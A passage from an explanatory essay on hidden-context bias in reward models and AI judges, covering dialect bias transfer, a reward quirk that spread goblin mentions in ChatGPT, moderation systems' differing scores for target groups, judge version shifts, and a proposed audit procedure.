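$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that raters compare every pair equally often. For example, a question might have three replies: a polite one, a plain one and a joke. Advice forum members make up 60% of the raters and rank the replies polite, plain, joke. The other 40% come from a gaming forum and rank them plain, joke, polite. The table leaves out each reply's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

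| Reply | Against polite | Against plain | Against joke | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Joke | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain reply wins, although 60% of raters prefer the polite one to it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures gives the plain reply a 58% chance of beating the polite one, when the real figure is 40%. The score difference is about 0.3, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the plain reply's odds by roughly 21. Without the joke in the comparisons, the polite reply would have won.

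That outcome may be acceptable, since nobody ranks the plain reply last. But it depends on which other replies were in the data, and no single ranking can match both forums' preferences. A reward model given the forum's name could rank the polite reply first in one forum and the plain reply first in the other.

Pooling can do more harm when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% of users who need it and is a loss of one unit to each of the others. The average benefit is then 1.2 units per user, but 80% of the votes go against including it. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone,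 because a vote records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

Their experiment used a different kind of hidden context, the criterion raters used to compare replies. In Anthropic's dialogue data, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

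The proposed remedy is to train the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, which should be wide where raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the 25% to 13% with one version of the method and to 20% with another, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. This makes sense for jailbreaks, where one group of raters has spotted a danger. It would be riskier where communities disagree, because an answer that one group loves and another dislikes also has a wide range, and always using the bottom of it would push the chatbot towards replies that nobody minds. The width is probably more useful as a sign that someone should find out who disagrees and why.

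### Whether the bias reaches trained models

Mathematically, a consistent bonus should affect a chatbot, but there is much less direct evidence that dialect or community biases do so in practice.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (*Aligning to What?*, 2025) trained small models on human preferences and measured covert prejudice before and after, using Hofmann and colleagues' method. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods, one of which used a separate reward model.

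Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE and neutral ones with SAE, and this pattern hardly changed after each kind of training. Training with DPO on Anthropic's data raised the average trait's probability after AAE texts, relative to SAE ones, by 0.175 on a logarithmic scale, or about 19%. Because this average includes good and bad traits, the rise doesn't mean that the model became more hostile. The rise was only about 5% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions. The pattern also remained when they used GPT-3.5 to translate nearly 75,000 of the training conversations into AAE.

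The study by Barnhart and colleagues is decent evidence that ordinary preference training doesn't remove covert prejudice, at least in small models trained by updating only a small set of added weights. It provides little evidence about whether a biased reward model passes its bias on to the chatbot. Barnhart and colleagues didn't measure how their reward model scored the two dialects, so we don't know whether it was biased. They also measured how the chatbot describes speakers, while a penalty on AAE replies would mainly affect how it writes.

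Christian and colleagues studied an earlier link, from the pretrained model to the reward model. They traced the Llama preference for words like "freedom" and the Gemma preference for words like "love" to probabilities in the pretrained models. They then trained reward models from both pretrained models and tested them every 1,000 steps. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. In further runs with different amounts of data, the Llama and Gemma reward models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to become similar. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after the same amount of training data.

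A reward model can inherit a preference that its developers never put in the training data. Christian and colleagues expect such preferences to affect chatbots, because the preferences show up among the highest-scoring words. But they didn't train any chatbots to check, and they didn't test dialect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the possibility that a reward model favouring its own base model's writing style could give inflated scores to a chatbot built on the same base, whatever the quality of its answers.

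The clearest case of a quirk in the rewards reaching a public chatbot involves word choice rather than communities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select gave higher scores to answers containing these words than to other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy answers as in other responses.

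OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's own answers as training data. The explanation is convincing, although OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to confirm it. This kind of spread is a problem for anyone who wants a reward model to adapt to communities. A developer might reward casual dialect only for users who ask for it, or rough jokes only in a forum that enjoys them, and then find the same behavior elsewhere.

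For community features, Demir and colleagues' training run comes closest, because their chatbot treated race and gender less evenly after training on a reward model's scores. None of these studies does the equivalent for dialect. Researchers would need to train copies of the same chatbot on two versions of a reward model, one with a measured penalty on AAE replies and one with that penalty removed. They would then compare the dialect of the chatbots' replies and how well each chatbot answers AAE prompts. AAE speakers should grade the results, since a judge with the same penalty could hide the problem. Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar circularity in toxicity research, where evaluations used Perspective's scores as both the target and the standard.

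### Different systems, different verdicts

Changing the judge can change which communities get the worst treatment. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with the name of one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to action. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so comparing scores across groups tests the effect of the target's identity. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for hateful sentences about two of the groups.

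| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

Fasching and Lelkes emphasise how much the systems' scores differ on identical sentences. This comparison is weaker than it looks because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in two systems. Some scores are a classifier's confidence, and others are ratings a chatbot gave on request. It is more informative to compare each system's scores for the two groups. OpenAI's service scored the groups very differently, while Mistral's barely distinguished between them, perhaps because it scored nearly everything close to 1.

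Many hate-speech policies protect religion but not political opinion, and under such a policy OpenAI's gap between targets may be warranted. But an operator should make that choice deliberately. Jigsaw is about to close Perspective, and a publisher that replaced it with OpenAI's service could go from a small gap between these groups to a large one without changing its rules. The versions tested are now old, so the publisher would have to measure the gap again.

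### A new version of the same judge

An operator who stays with one supplier faces a similar problem whenever the supplier updates the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals, then checked how much of each model's top 30% changed between versions.

| Update | Change in the top 30% | Excess over rerunning one version |
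|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because the judges sampled their outputs, so even the same version gave different scores on a second run. That randomness accounts for most of the change for Qwen and Mistral but very little of it for Gemma. The new Mistral version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% was largely arbitrary. Picking that 30% completely at random would have changed 70% of the set.

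The Gemma results show why checking the average isn't enough. The new version was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter overall, a difference that could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. An update could similarly make a judge harsher on one community and more lenient on another without changing the average. Zhang and Yang didn't test for this because their proposals carried no information about communities.

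In a control test, adding irrelevant facts to a prompt narrowed the gap between old and new versions at least as much as adding relevant ones, so the relevant facts had no measurable effect beyond that of the extra text.

### How to audit a judge

An audit that could separate warranted from unwarranted changes would combine the best parts of these experiments.

1. **Write paired items.** Community members write the same content in two dialects, or auditors attach two different forum names, authors or parent comments to one text. For a reward model, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed or compares margins, to rule out offsets.
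2. **Run a control.** The judge also scores the original a second time and scores a paraphrase in the same dialect, after people have confirmed that it keeps the meaning. Where the test adds context, the control adds neutral text of the same length.
3. **Collect human labels with and without the context.** Two separate panels from the relevant community answer the question that the judge is supposed to answer, and only one of them sees the context. Several people label each item, and the auditor records the share who object instead of only the majority verdict.
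4. **Compare the two changes item by item.** If the judge's verdict moves and the panels agree with each other, the change is probably unwarranted. If the panels differ and the judge doesn't move, it is missing context that matters. Both faults can occur in one judge, and an average could hide them.
5. **Report false alarms and missed harm for each community.** These rates should come from real messages, because edited pairs don't show how often a problem arises in practice.

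The last step needs the most labelling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, an auditor needs about 430 harmless messages from each community. Detecting that a judge catches 90% of harm in one community but 80% in another takes about 200 harmful messages from each. If 1% of messages are harmful, finding 200 at random means labelling about 20,000 per community. Auditors can label fewer by oversampling messages that the judge scored as harmful, provided they also label a random sample of the rest, to find harm the judge missed, and weight the results accordingly.

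The operator should repeat the audit whenever the judge changes. Zhang and Yang propose a smaller check for updates, which uses 48 fixed texts and about 200 calls to the model. It tests first whether the judge gives nearly every text the same score, then whether the rankings have changed, and then whether the scores have shifted in a simple way that the operator can correct. That may be enough to catch a failure like Mistral's, but 48 texts split across four communities is only twelve each, far too few to show that one community's false alarms have doubled.
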